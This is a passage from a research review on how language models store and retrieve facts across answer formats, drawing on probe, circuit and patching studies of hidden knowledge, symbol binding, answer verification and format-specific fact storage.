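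On 56 percent of questions, none of the model's 1,000 answers was right. On 9 percent of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it. An answer with a 0.3 percent chance per attempt would appear at least once in 1,000 attempts 95 percent of the time, so the model was very unlikely to give these missing right answers on any one attempt.

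Luck can't explain the result. The 9 percent is about a sixth of the questions on which every attempt failed, and a random scorer would match that only if each list had about five wrong candidates. The real lists were much longer, with about 60 wrong candidates for every right one.

Hidden knowledge of this kind is hard to use. At temperature 0, the models answered correctly 21.2 percent of the time. Choosing the candidate answer with the highest probe score raised this to 23.7 percent. When the researchers added the missing correct answers to the lists of candidates, the same method reached 32.0 percent, but adding them requires already knowing the answers.

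### Does the probe read knowledge or plausibility?

A classifier trained on right and wrong answers might learn what right answers usually look like instead of detecting what the model has stored. *Inside-Out* guards against this in several ways. It trains the classifier on wrong answers that the model itself generated, because with invented ones the classifier could succeed by detecting which answers the model assigns low probability. It uses training questions that the model could answer, so that the classifier learns to compare answers to the same question and not just to detect whether the model knows the subject. It also keeps the training questions separate from the test questions. The measure compares answers to the same question, so an easy question can't inflate the score.

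Despite these safeguards, a probe could learn to favour tidy, typical names. The right answers in its training data were the model's answers at temperature 0 that exactly matched the reference spelling, while the wrong ones were random draws at a temperature of 2, where a model produces many odd answers. The reference answers that the researchers added by hand are also tidy names, so the probe could favour them for that reason.

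In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) show how much plausibility can contribute to a probe's accuracy. They asked models whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. A probe on Qwen3-0.6B scored a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96 percent of the time. A probe given the conclusions without the premises did so 82 percent of the time, because an invalid conclusion often sounds odd by itself. When the invalid conclusion used the same words with the roles swapped, accuracy was 59 percent without the premises and 92 percent with them. For recalled facts, the equivalent control is a probe given the candidate answers without the question.

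Villuri and colleagues also argue that output probabilities contain most of what people call hidden knowledge. Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" to all 1,200 of their questions, though the correct answer to half of them was "no". But its log-odds for "yes" were higher for a valid conclusion than for an invalid one 89 percent of the time, and moving the threshold for "yes" raised its accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the log-odds ranked the valid conclusion above the invalid one 98 percent of the time, and the probe did so 99 percent of the time.

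But a bias towards "yes" can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because it doesn't change the order of the candidates. The tasks also differ. Villuri and colleagues put all the necessary information in the prompt, so their models did not have to recall anything.

The way *Inside-Out* measured P(True) could explain part of the gap. Models had to reply "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect, and Villuri and colleagues found that the choice of letters can distort a model's verdict. With one arrangement of letters, Qwen3-4B ranked nearly all the pairs backwards. P(True) performed too well in *Inside-Out* for a full reversal to have happened there, but a milder distortion would make the visible score look worse than it should. The definition also requires the probe to beat every visible score, and *Inside-Out* tested three. It did not test a frequency-corrected score like the one Rodriguez and colleagues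 later derived.

Another control is to test whether a probe on a different model's activations predicts the first model's errors just as well. If it does, the signal may only reflect which questions are hard. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. Probes on other models did about as well as probes on the model itself, partly because two models were, on average, both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions. On questions that only one of the two models got right, probes on the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5 percent for facts and none for mathematics. A model's activations therefore seem to contain some information about its own memory, but not much.

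Probes may also fail outside the material they were trained on. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) tested 16 open models and found that common probes for truth did not transfer reliably. In some settings they did worse than asking the model. The probe in *Inside-Out* was trained and tested on the same four subjects, so its results don't show how well it would rank answers on other subjects, such as chemistry.

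### Facts never stored and facts not recalled

Because outsiders can't read the activations of most commercial models, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* uses only the models' answers to look for facts that they know but fail to recall. Its benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each.

To test whether a model has stored a fact, the researchers give it the original passage up to just before the answer. One passage describes how three former members of Friends Again formed the band Love and Money with a bassist, and stops before his name, Bobby Paterson. The model must continue the passage or answer a question about the missing name, without reasoning first. A fact counts as encoded if the model gets more than half of eight answers right on either task.

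To test recall, the researchers remove the passage and ask the model four questions. Two ask for the bassist and two ask which band he formed. The model counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four. The researchers use the results to sort each fact into one of five profiles, and the table gives the percentage of facts in each.

| Model | Not encoded | Encoded, never recalled | Recalled only with reasoning | Recalled directly | Not encoded, but right with reasoning |
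|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 19.6 | 10.3 | 65.7 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 98 percent of the facts and GPT-5 had encoded 95 percent, but without reasoning they failed to recall 26 and 34 percent. The smallest model's errors came mostly from missing facts, while the largest models' errors came mostly from failures of recall. Rare facts were also mostly encoded but often not recalled. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5 percent of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5 percent from the least-viewed fifth, but its direct recall of the encoded facts fell from 84.6 to 63.3 percent.

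The definitions exaggerate the contrast, because a model needs to pass only one of two tests to have encoded a fact but all four to know it. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of passing any test, independently of the others. It will encode 99 percent of facts and know 66 percent, although storage and recall are equally easy for it. If the chance per test were 96 percent for popular facts and 89 percent for rare ones, recall rates would be 85 and 63 percent, close to the actual figures, with almost no difference in encoding. Results for the same fact are surely correlated, which makes the artificial gap smaller, so this calculation shows only how large it could be.

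A fairer comparison uses the two questions that ask for the same name as the passage does. GPT-5 answered both correctly for 83 percent of the facts it had encoded. It missed at least one question for about one in six facts that it could complete in the original passage, a smaller but still substantial rate.

### Supplying the first token

The original passage may help a model by narrowing down the possible answers. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tests a much smaller hint, which is to start the model's reply with the first token of the right answer and let it continue. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions with answers of at least two tokens. Starting the reply with a random token lowered accuracy in every model.

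The hint also gives away part of the answer, so a corrected error doesn't prove that the model had stored the fact. Sok and colleagues compared right first tokens with wrong ones that suited the same type of answer and were equally probable beforehand. Models continued the right ones more confidently. Reasoning without a hint could also correct most of the errors that the hint corrected. Both results suggest that the hint often works by helping the model retrieve something it had stored.

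Even so, the fact may be only weakly stored. In the earlier made-up example of a disease and its cure, a right candidate that was 1.5 standard deviations stronger than the average wrong one had a 5 percent chance of beating 1,000 wrong candidates. If the first token, given as a hint, eliminates all but 10 of them, the chance rises to 49 percent. The hint would correct nearly half of the errors without making the stored fact any stronger.

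### Why reasoning helps recall

Reasoning can help a model recall a fact even when the answer doesn't have to be worked out. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, models trained to reason recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and fewer than 20 percent of the facts they had not encoded. The gains were larger where direct recall was weaker. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones.

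The models trained to reason gave right answers more consistently over eight attempts when they reasoned. More varied guesses can't explain this, though they could make at least one guess more likely to be right. The Gemma 3 models, which were only prompted to think step by step, became less consistent.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested what the reasoning does by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6 percent without reasoning to 26.2 percent on one set of factual questions, and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on another. A single copy of the sentence helped less. The model can evidently use the extra tokens for computation even when the text is meaningless. However, very long filler lowered the results, and filler of any length did worse than real reasoning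 over many attempts.

The content of the reasoning accounts for the rest. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the others back to the model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain. For example, when the model was asked for the tenth king of Nepal, it first named Jitari Malla, but it correctly named Birendra when it was given its own list of the earlier kings.

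The method can also lead to wrong answers, because the model can recall false facts. On the first set of questions, 41 percent of final answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was correct, compared with 26 percent when at least one was false. Hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, which explains part of this gap, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

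Training can also make recall more reliable. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models need training to reason in the way that best helps their recall. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, can lead it to directly give answers that it rarely gave before, without teaching it new facts. The reward works only if the model occasionally produces the right answer, so the method would do little for the answers in *Inside-Out* that never appeared in 1,000 attempts.

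### Graded access or separate knowledge?

Graded access predicts much of this, including the benefit of any hint that narrows the choice. But in the strict version of the account, formats differ only in how strongly a fact must be stored, so every format should rank the candidates in the same order. For the Volvo B58, the model is most likely to answer BMW and least likely to answer Volvo Buses, while the probe ranks Volvo Buses first. Different thresholds can't change the order, so the account needs an additional factor, such as a bias toward common names.

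Similarly, models have difficulty with reversed questions in free response, but in multiple choice nine of the 13 models tested on WikiProfile did better on those questions than on ones that followed the direction of the passage. If the formats are otherwise comparable, a single strength of knowledge for each kind of question can't explain both results. The formats may not be comparable, though, because the multiple-choice options differ between directions. For example, one question asks which band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and the options include Friends Again, which a model can rule out without knowing the answer.

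GPT-5's results also fit poorly with the idea that each fact has a single strength in the model. It answered both forward questions for 83 percent of encoded facts, both reverse questions for 74 percent, and all four for about 65 percent. The last figure should be close to 74 percent if one strength determined performance in both directions, and about 61 percent if the two directions were unrelated. However, each direction requires a different name, and a rare name may be hard to produce even when the model has stored the link well.

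These findings don't establish separate knowledge either. P(True), the probe and multiple choice all show the model the answer, but free response doesn't. Seeing "Volvo Buses" may lead the model to information about that company that the question alone doesn't bring up. That information could be in a single store that the model searches more easily when given the answer, or in parameters used only to judge answers. The evidence from reasoning is equally ambiguous, since reasoning could give the model more time to search one store or let it use parameters that normally serve other formats. Researchers can test these possibilities by switching off the parameters that a model uses to produce an answer and checking whether it still ranks that answer first.

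## How does a model turn what it knows into a letter or a verdict?

To answer a multiple-choice question about Australia's capital, a model has to work out that Canberra is the right option and then output its letter. Researchers call matching options to letters "symbol binding", and a model can fail at it even if it knows the capital. To verify a claim, a model similarly has to convert what it knows into the word "true" or "false". Several studies have traced these conversions through the network.

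The models discussed here process text in a stack of 28 to 80 layers. Every token has its own activations, and each layer adds to them. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and others called MLPs process each token separately. The model predicts the next token from the last token's activations.

Information travels only from earlier tokens to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones. When the model reads "(A) Sydney", it can't yet take option B into account, and a head in layer 12 can't use anything the model computes in layer 22.

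### Finding the letter

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, answers exam questions from MMLU. Of the model's more than 5,000 components, 45 accounted for 80 percent of the positive direct effect on the score of the right letter. When the researchers replaced the activations of those 45 with activations from a different question, the model mostly gave the right letter for that other question.

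Some of the heads, which the study calls content gatherers, copy information from the text of the right option to the last token of the prompt. "Correct letter" heads then use that information to find the option's label and raise its score. They seem to identify the label partly by its place in the list, such as "second item". The same signal still worked when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, but only a third to a half as well.

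The 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla scored 26 percent on MMLU when it had to give a letter, which is close to guessing, and 32 percent when researchers compared the probabilities of the answer texts. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 68 percent with letters and 65 percent with answer texts. The smaller model evidently had a little knowledge that it couldn't express as a letter.

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) separates symbol binding from knowledge with a task that requires no prior knowledge. The prompt says, for example, that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists four colours. Every model tested named the colour correctly every time when it didn't have to choose a letter. Olmo 7B, an open model with public snapshots from its training, went from near chance to near 100 percent on the lettered version between training steps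 80,000 and 100,000. Before that point, a low score on a multiple-choice exam would have been weak evidence that it lacked the knowledge being tested.

The researchers also used patching to find where the model chooses its letter. They ran the instruction-tuned Olmo on a question whose right answer was A, and replaced the last token's activations with those from a version of the question whose right answer was B. Doing this at layer 24 of 32 switched the model's answer to B, and a single attention head accounted for the effect. The same layer mattered for the colour task and for much harder questions about everyday situations.

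When the options had unusual labels such as Q, Z, R and X, Olmo first raised the scores of A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt, and switched to the listed letters only at layer 29. This may be because layer 24 determines the position of the answer and layer 29 supplies its label.

### Choosing an option before choosing its letter

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked for these steps earlier in the prompt, before the model has to answer. They trained probes on easy science questions in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. One probe read the activations at the line break after each option and predicted whether the model would choose that option. It became more accurate through the middle layers. Without further training, it also picked out the right option every time in a version of the colour task.

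Another probe used tokens after the list of four options to predict which one the model would choose. This already worked in the middle layers for the line break after the last option, but only in later layers for the words "Answer: (".

This result alone doesn't show what the probe detected, because in an ordinary list the second option is always B. Wong and colleagues therefore shuffled the letters and left the option texts in place. A list might then run (C) Sydney, (A) Canberra, (D) Melbourne, (B) Perth, so the right answer is the second option but has the letter A. They tested the probe on these prompts without retraining it. Applied to this example, the results are as follows:

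| Where the probe reads | Does it find "second option"? | Does it find "letter A"? |
|---|---|---|
| Line break after the last option, middle layers | Yes | No |
| "Answer: (", late layers | No | Yes |

The models therefore represent the chosen option first by its place in the list, and by its letter only just before they answer. Wong and colleagues describe two stages, in which a model selects an option and then binds it to a letter.

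To test whether the models use these signals, the researchers also patched them, copying them from one run to another. Patching the winner signal had almost no effect at the line break after the options, but it controlled the answer at the opening bracket just before the letter. This is evidence against the models committing early to one option, at least in the form that the probe detects.

The scores of individual options did affect the answer. Wong and colleagues moved the right answer to a different letter, then gave its score from the original prompt to whichever option now had its old letter. This restored 75 to 87 percent of the original letter's lost support in Llama and 38 to 45 percent in Qwen. Copying the score between options with the same text restored less than 5 percent. They suggest that the score is tied to the letter. A simpler reading is that a model tends to answer with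 the letter of whichever option has the highest score. The right text probably has a high score in both prompts, in which case copying it from one to the other would change nothing.

Scores of this kind can't explain every answer. If a question asks which of four cities is furthest south and option A is Sydney, the model can't score Sydney when it reads it, because the answer depends on the cities still to come. If the question comes after the list, the model can't score any option as it reads it. Some Llama models still answer well in that order, and they rely on largely the same attention heads as when the question comes first. Models must therefore also be able to compare the options after reading all of them.

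### How the wrong letter comes out

The last step is largely copying, and a model can copy the wrong option. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, gave models from four families factual questions that they could answer, then added a passage arguing for a wrong option. In Llama-3, one attention head in layer 17 had by far the largest effect on the answer. It copied whichever option it attended to, and the passage shifted its attention to the wrong one. Replacing the head's output with its output from a run without the passage restored much of the right answer's probability. A model can therefore give a wrong letter because a few heads select the wrong option, even though its stored knowledge has not changed.

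Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, measured how often something like this happens without a misleading passage. They trained two probes on a model's activations, a "knowledge" probe to predict the right option and a "prediction" probe to predict the option the model would choose. The knowledge probe's accuracy minus the model's is a measure of hidden knowledge.

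| Test | Llama 3.1 8B accuracy | Knowledge probe's gain | Qwen 2.5 7B accuracy | Knowledge probe's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) | 56.7% | +19.6 | 58.8% | +21.3 |
| BBQ-Age (stereotypes about age) | 59.9% | +29.3 | 83.2% | +9.3 |
| GSM8k (arithmetic word problems) | 32.6% | +4.1 | 47.8% | +2.5 |
| MMLU, humanities | 58.6% | +3.4 | 59.9% | +2.6 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 54.7% | +0.2 | 65.2% | +0.2 |
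| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 85.0% | +0.2 | 90.9% | 0.0 |

The gap is large for misconceptions and stereotypes but close to zero on most tests of knowledge. On those tests, when the model picks a wrong letter, the probe usually can't find the right answer either.

Some of the large gaps may have little to do with hidden knowledge, because a probe can also learn patterns in a test's answers. The right answer to about half of the BBQ questions is "undetermined", which Llama chose in only 13 to 27 percent of cases. A probe trained on the answer key can learn that this option is often right. Similarly, a probe trained on TruthfulQA could learn to avoid popular answers.

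Park and colleagues then tried to correct the mismatch. Each probe has one direction in the activations for each option, and in the late layers the knowledge directions were almost perpendicular to the prediction directions. Their method makes the smallest change to the activations that sets each option's prediction score equal to its knowledge score. For example, if the knowledge scores for A to D were 0, 2, 1 and 0, and the prediction scores were 3, 1, 0 and 0, the method would change the prediction scores to 0, 2, 1 and 0. The model would then tend to choose B instead of A.

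With this method, Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 56.7 to 73.5 percent, close to the knowledge probe's 76.3 percent. Directions found in multiple choice also raised Qwen's accuracy in free response, from 41.7 to 44.2 percent, so they must represent more than letters. But directions learned on one test mostly didn't help on others, except between tests of similar skills. A direction that represented what the model knows in general should have transferred more widely.

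### Where the triage errors come from

In the medical study described earlier, a small Gemma model judged the urgency of cases better in free text than in multiple choice, mainly because in multiple choice it chose B when the answer was C. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* also looked inside that model and two others, a larger Gemma and Qwen3-8B. Each prompt described a patient, and the multiple-choice version then added an instruction to choose a letter.

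A probe reading the patient's description could tell emergencies from other cases almost perfectly in both formats, scoring between 0.95 and 1.00, where 0.5 is guessing. The match between formats follows largely from the design, as the study acknowledges, because the description comes before the instruction and earlier tokens can't depend on later ones.

The more informative measurements come from the last token before the answer. The researchers broke the activations down into thousands of recurring patterns, called features, and identified a few that respond to medical content. In multiple choice, none of these medical features was active at that token. In the two Gemma models, features that were most active on the wording of the multiple-choice instruction accounted for over 91 percent of the measured influence on the scores of the answer letters.

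This suggests that the format dominates when the model answers, but it doesn't show that the format causes the errors. The probe for emergencies did worse at the last token in free text too. It scored 0.87 in multiple choice and 0.88 in free text for the small Gemma, 0.84 and 0.80 for the larger one, and close to chance in both formats for Qwen. A loss of information that occurs in both formats can't explain the difference between them. Switching off or adjusting the features most closely linked to the format changed at most 2 of the small Gemma's 60 answers.

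The first version of *Internal Representation, Not Clinical Knowledge* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the failure comes from the output format, not from how the model represents the case. The revised version supports the same account more cautiously. It finds the strongest correlates of the effect near the point where the model chooses its answer, but leaves the cause open.

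### Checking a sum without adding it up

To verify an answer, a model must compare what it knows with the answer in the prompt. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) traces how four small models do this with simple addition. A prompt might say that Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more, state that 5 + 8 = 16, and conclude that she has 13 apples. The model must say whether the solution is valid. All four models complete "5 + 8 =" correctly every time.

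The researchers tested pairs of prompts, one with an error and one without, and counted a pair as correct only if the model judged both correctly, so a model that always replied "valid" would score zero. In some pairs, the error appeared only in the sum, so the sum conflicted with the conclusion. In others, the sum and the conclusion contained the same wrong number.

| Model | Error in the sum only | Same error in sum and conclusion |
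|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 89.5% | 41.0% |

The mathematics model caught nearly every error when the two numbers conflicted and almost none when they matched. It was evidently comparing the numbers instead of checking the addition.

Bertolazzi and colleagues found attention heads in the lower and middle layers that compare the sum with the conclusion. These "consistency heads" link the digits of the two numbers when they match. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the researchers took the attention patterns of six such heads from a prompt with conflicting numbers, amplified them about threefold, and inserted them into prompts where the same wrong number appeared in both places. The model then rejected many more of these errors.

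The models compute the sum too late for these heads to use it. A probe could read the correct sum from Qwen's activations only in the upper layers, after the comparison had taken place. The researchers added activations from layer 22, where the sum is available, to layer 1 at the next token. Accuracy on matching errors rose by around 81 points, with little loss on the other kind. This type of repair significantly improved three of the four models.

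The study also reports how much its circuits overlap. A circuit is the set of connections between components that produces a behaviour. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the circuits for detecting an error in the sum and an error in the conclusion share 49 connections. These make up 92 percent of the smaller circuit, but only 20 percent of all the connections that appear in either circuit. Across the four models, the shared connections made up 75 to 92 percent of the smaller circuit.

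These figures show that models use much the same circuit for both kinds of error, but they don't compare adding with checking. The evidence that adding and checking are separate is that they occur in different layers and that the repair worked. The separation explains why a model accepts a wrong answer to a sum it could have worked out, but not why ChatGPT rejected 7+8=15 after giving that answer itself.

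### From small models and arithmetic to recalled facts

Models can also use mostly the same computation for checking across answer formats. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) studied five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters that graded texts either on a scale of 1 to 5 or with a label such as "yes" or "no". One of them, Gemma-3-12B, gave two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake a similarity score of 3 out of 5, then answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

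The researchers traced the circuit for each format and found that the circuits share a part in the middle to late layers, which they call the latent evaluator. Separate branches near the output turn its judgement into a number or a word. When Gemma-3-12B judged whether sentences were grammatical, 3 of the 17 heads they analysed served both formats, 9 served only the rating and 5 served only the yes-or-no answer.

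Switching off the shared part ruined the models' ratings of texts but hardly changed Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on true-or-false claims about the world, which went from 81.5 to 84.0 percent. Switching off an equal number of random components reduced that accuracy to 48 percent. Qwen therefore doesn't seem to need the latent evaluator to verify facts. The same test was inconclusive for Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy fell to about 48 percent with either set of components switched off.

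In multiple choice and in these ratings, the formats share the step that evaluates the content and differ in the late step that produces a letter, number or word. In arithmetic, models use different layers to produce an answer and to check it. Facts could resemble either case. A model computes a sum but retrieves a capital, and "Canberra is the capital of Australia" contains no numbers to compare. The nearest equivalent of the surface check might be whether two names often appear together, which is also one explanation for why the models in Davidson and colleagues' study accepted outdated answers.

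The multiple-choice studies provide little evidence about retrieval because they were designed to avoid it. The colour task puts the answer in the prompt, and Lieberum and colleagues left how Chinchilla knows which option is right to later work. The studies also show that symbol binding improves with size and training, so binding failures probably cause fewer errors in today's largest models than in small ones.

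In medical triage, larger models only sometimes share the small Gemma's problem with letters. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested six deployed models on 60 cases written in patients' own language. They averaged 84.4 percent when limited to a one-letter reply and 78.7 percent in free text. But *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* cites an earlier test on emergency asthma in which GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models were right at most 24 percent of the time with a forced letter and every time in free text. Two Claude models showed no such drop.

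The circuit studies also trace answers that a model gives immediately. When a model writes out its reasoning instead, each result it writes passes through the lowest layers again. If it writes "5 + 8 = 13" before judging Jane's apples, the correct sum is available to its consistency heads, much as in Bertolazzi and colleagues' repair.

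## Is the same fact stored separately for each format?

Most research on how models retrieve facts has used a single format, in which the model continues a sentence such as "The capital of Australia is". Elhelo and colleagues compared retrieval across formats and concluded that models store facts separately for each format, at least in part. Their experiments are the main evidence for the separate-knowledge account.

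### How a model retrieves a fact

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, 2023) studied how two early models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete sentences like "Beats Music is owned by". They describe three steps. First, MLPs in the early layers add information about the subject to the last token of its name. For the American football player Joe Montana, for example, the researchers could read words such as "NFL" and "quarterback" from that token. Information about the relation ("is owned by") then reaches the last token of the prompt. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to pull the right attribute, "Apple", from the subject's token. When the researchers stopped the prompt's last token from reading the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60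 percent.

This account suggests that the model stores a fact only once. Its early layers retrieve what it knows about Australia when they process the name, which appears in both open and true-or-false questions.

Other findings complicate the account even for a single format. Geva and colleagues found that the heads in the last step often store subject-attribute pairs in their own parameters. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, found a head in the smallest GPT-2 that responds mainly to prompts about countries and can map some countries to their capitals by itself.

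*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) describes factual recall as a sum of several contributions. Some attention heads raise the scores of facts about the subject whatever the question, such as "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt asks for his country. Others raise the scores of all answers of the right type, such as every country. The right answer scores highest because both kinds of head raise its score. A model can therefore store the information behind one answer in several places, and it might rely on those places to different degrees in different formats.

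### Do facts become available in every format at once?

Elhelo and colleagues first looked at how facts appear during training, using snapshots of OLMo 3 and 230 facts about capitals, official languages, landmarks, company headquarters and musicians' instruments. They tested each fact in six formats. Two were cloze formats, in which the model continues a plain sentence or fills a marked blank. The others were free response, verification, multiple choice and negative multiple choice, in which the model picks, for example, the city that is *not* the capital.

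A fact counts as available in a format if the probability of the right answer's first token, adjusted for chance and averaged over wordings, is above 0.6. A format counts as working once at least a quarter of the facts are available in it. If the model stores each fact once for all formats, a fact available in any format should be available in every other working format. For example, if a model already completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" when multiple choice starts to work, it should also pick Canberra from a list.

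In the 7-billion-parameter model, the fact had not appeared by the expected snapshot in 47.9 percent of 1,031 cases, where a case is one fact in one format. The rate was 50.3 percent in the 32-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's rate stayed near half at thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8, but the larger model's rate fell to 33.5 percent at 0.8, where fewer cases qualified for the test.

| Format | When it started to work (training step) | Facts that appeared on time |
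|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 99,000 | 72.3% |
| Verification | Last stage of pretraining | 65.3% |
| Free response | 85,000 | 49.7% |
| Filling a blank | 70,000 | 47.4% |
| Negative multiple choice | 868,000 | 41.9% |
| Continuing a sentence | 70,000 | 31.9% |

This test is strict because up to three quarters of the facts may still be unavailable in a format when it starts to work. Suppose a model stores each fact once, with a single strength. When free response starts to work, 60 percent of the facts are strong enough for filling a blank, but only 25 percent are strong enough for free response. At least 35 of every 60 facts available for filling a blank would then be unavailable for free response, although both formats use the same store. The result therefore counts against a single store that every format can access equally well, but not against one with graded access, where some formats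 need stronger facts than others.

The threshold could also cause failures in a format that lets the model start its answer in many ways. A model might continue "The capital city of Australia is" with "Canberra" half of the time and with "located" or "a" otherwise. The probability of "Canberra" would then be 0.5, below the threshold of 0.6, so the fact would count as unavailable. This may be why so few facts appeared on time in plain sentences, the only format without a cue such as "Answer:".

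Graded access predicts that facts should mostly fail to carry over from easy formats to hard ones, and this is what happened. Facts already available in a format where the model writes the answer appeared on time in other formats, excluding verification, in 40 to 90 percent of cases. For facts already available in multiple choice or its negative form, the range was 3 to 42 percent. Elhelo and colleagues suggest that choosing an answer requires less knowledge of a fact than writing it.

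Graded access doesn't explain why more than a quarter of the facts were late in multiple choice, which should be easier than writing the answer, but symbol binding might. An earlier Olmo model learned to match options to letters between training steps 80,000 and 100,000. This test numbered its options instead, and OLMo 3 may still have been matching many answers to the wrong number when multiple choice started to work.

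The same researchers measured the interaction between fact and format. The table shows how much of the variation in the log-probability of the right answer comes from each of four sources in the final 7-billion-parameter model.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Fact (some are easier in every format) | 35% |
| Format (some are easier for every fact) | 3% |
| Particular combination of fact and format | 23% |
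| Wording | 39% |

The particular combination of fact and format clearly matters, but the share that a fact carries across all formats is larger.

The size of an interaction depends on the measurement scale, and this scale magnifies differences near chance. In a four-option question, the adjustment for chance turns a probability of 25 percent into 0. The researchers then add 0.0000001 and take the logarithm, which gives −16.1. A probability of 26 percent gives −4.3, and 100 percent gives 0. On this scale, the step from 25 to 26 percent is therefore almost three times as large as the step from 26 to 100.

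### Switching off one fact in one format

Elhelo and colleagues then searched inside other open models for the parts that support one fact in one format. The search uses a mask, which is a list of switches, one for each attention head and each neuron (a single unit in an MLP). For a target such as France's capital in free response, a training procedure adjusts the switches until the selected parts meet four conditions as closely as possible:

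- **Necessity.** With the selected parts switched off, the probability of "Paris" falls to the level of chance.
- **Sufficiency.** With "France" replaced by meaningless characters, restoring only the selected parts' activations from an intact run brings "Paris" back.
- **Specificity.** Neither intervention changes the results for other capitals in free response, or for France's capital in other formats.
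- **Sparsity.** The mask selects as few parts as possible.

The researchers trained one mask for each combination of fact and format in three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and repeated the search on a smaller set of facts in Gemma-2-27B. They replaced the plain-sentence format, which doesn't suit instruction-tuned models, with two-step questions, such as asking for the capital of the country where a landmark stands. They tested each mask on wordings it had not been trained on.

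For official languages in OLMo-2-7B, switching off the selected parts lowered accuracy on the target fact in the target format by 29 to 89 percent, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats and on other facts in the same format changed by at most 8 percent. Restoring the selected parts recovered 69 to 102 percent of the accuracy the model lost without the subject's name. In Gemma-2-27B, accuracy on the target fell by 10 to 93 percent, while accuracy elsewhere changed by at most 2 percent.

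In the main experiment, the researchers did not let two masks for the same fact share any parts. When they lifted this rule, only about 5 percent of the neurons selected by either of two masks appeared in both. Random sets of neurons from the same layers overlapped by 0.4 percent, so the formats seem to share a small set of neurons.

### Which formats are hardest to isolate

Some formats were easier to separate than others. Elhelo and colleagues score each mask from 0 to 1 by averaging three numbers:

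entanglement = [ (1 − loss on the target) + change on other facts + change in other formats ] / 3

A score of 0 means the mask removes the target completely and affects nothing else. The average was 0.11 for formats where the model writes the answer and 0.21 for formats where it judges or chooses one. Verification scored highest, at 0.25.

A mask can score higher without doing more damage elsewhere. Suppose a mask lowers the target's accuracy by 80 percent, other facts' by 3 percent and other formats' by 10 percent. Its score is (0.20 + 0.03 + 0.10) / 3, or 0.11. A mask that does the same damage elsewhere but lowers the target's accuracy by only 50 percent scores 0.21. The masks for choice formats may therefore score higher mainly because they lower the target's accuracy less. Sharing between formats could still be the reason, because the specificity condition penalises a mask for selecting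 parts that other formats need.

The last experiment let the models write out their reasoning before answering. When Gemma-2-9B was asked which country a landmark is in, switching off the parts for the format being tested lowered accuracy by 20 to 72 percent if the model answered immediately, but by only 12 to 30 percent if it reasoned first. Switching off the parts for a different format, chosen for each fact to do the most damage, lowered accuracy by at most 8 percent without reasoning and by 11 to 31 percent with it.

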